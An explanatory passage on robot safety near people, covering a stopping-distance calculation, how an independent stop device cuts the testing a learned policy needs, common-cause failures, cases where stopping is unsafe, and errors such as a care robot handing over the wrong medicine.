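For a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a robot speed of 1 metre per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a braking time of 0.3 seconds and a margin of 0.1 metres, the required distance $S$ is 0.99 metres. At twice the robot speed and the same braking force, it is about 2 metres. The formula does not include the policy, so the required distance would be the same if engineers replaced the network with one that chose actions at random.

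Such a device also reduces the testing that the policy needs. Suppose the device fails to stop the robot once in every 1,000 times that it should. Injuries will then stay below one per million hours if the policy makes fewer than one dangerous move per 1,000 hours. Showing this takes about 3,000 hours without a dangerous move, instead of three million hours without an injury. The device's failure rate must also be tested, but 3,000 trials of the device are far easier to arrange than three million hours of driving.

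The calculation assumes that the device and the policy fail independently. If both use the same camera, glare could make both fail at once, removing most of the benefit. The device must also be able to detect the person. A scanner near the floor might miss someone leaning over the robot's path from a platform. Frequent stops make the robot less useful, which may tempt its owner to reduce the distance.

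Stopping isn't always safe. A legged robot may fall over if its motors lose power, and an arm may drop what it is carrying. A force limit that is adequate for an empty gripper is too high for one holding a knife, so a robot can be validated for work alongside people only for a particular application. This is one reason ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" in the standard.

Some harmful actions are slow and gentle. A care robot can hand a patient the wrong medicine without breaking any limit on speed, force or distance. The policy itself has to choose correctly to prevent this kind of error, so the safety case again depends on how many realistic tests the policy has passed.
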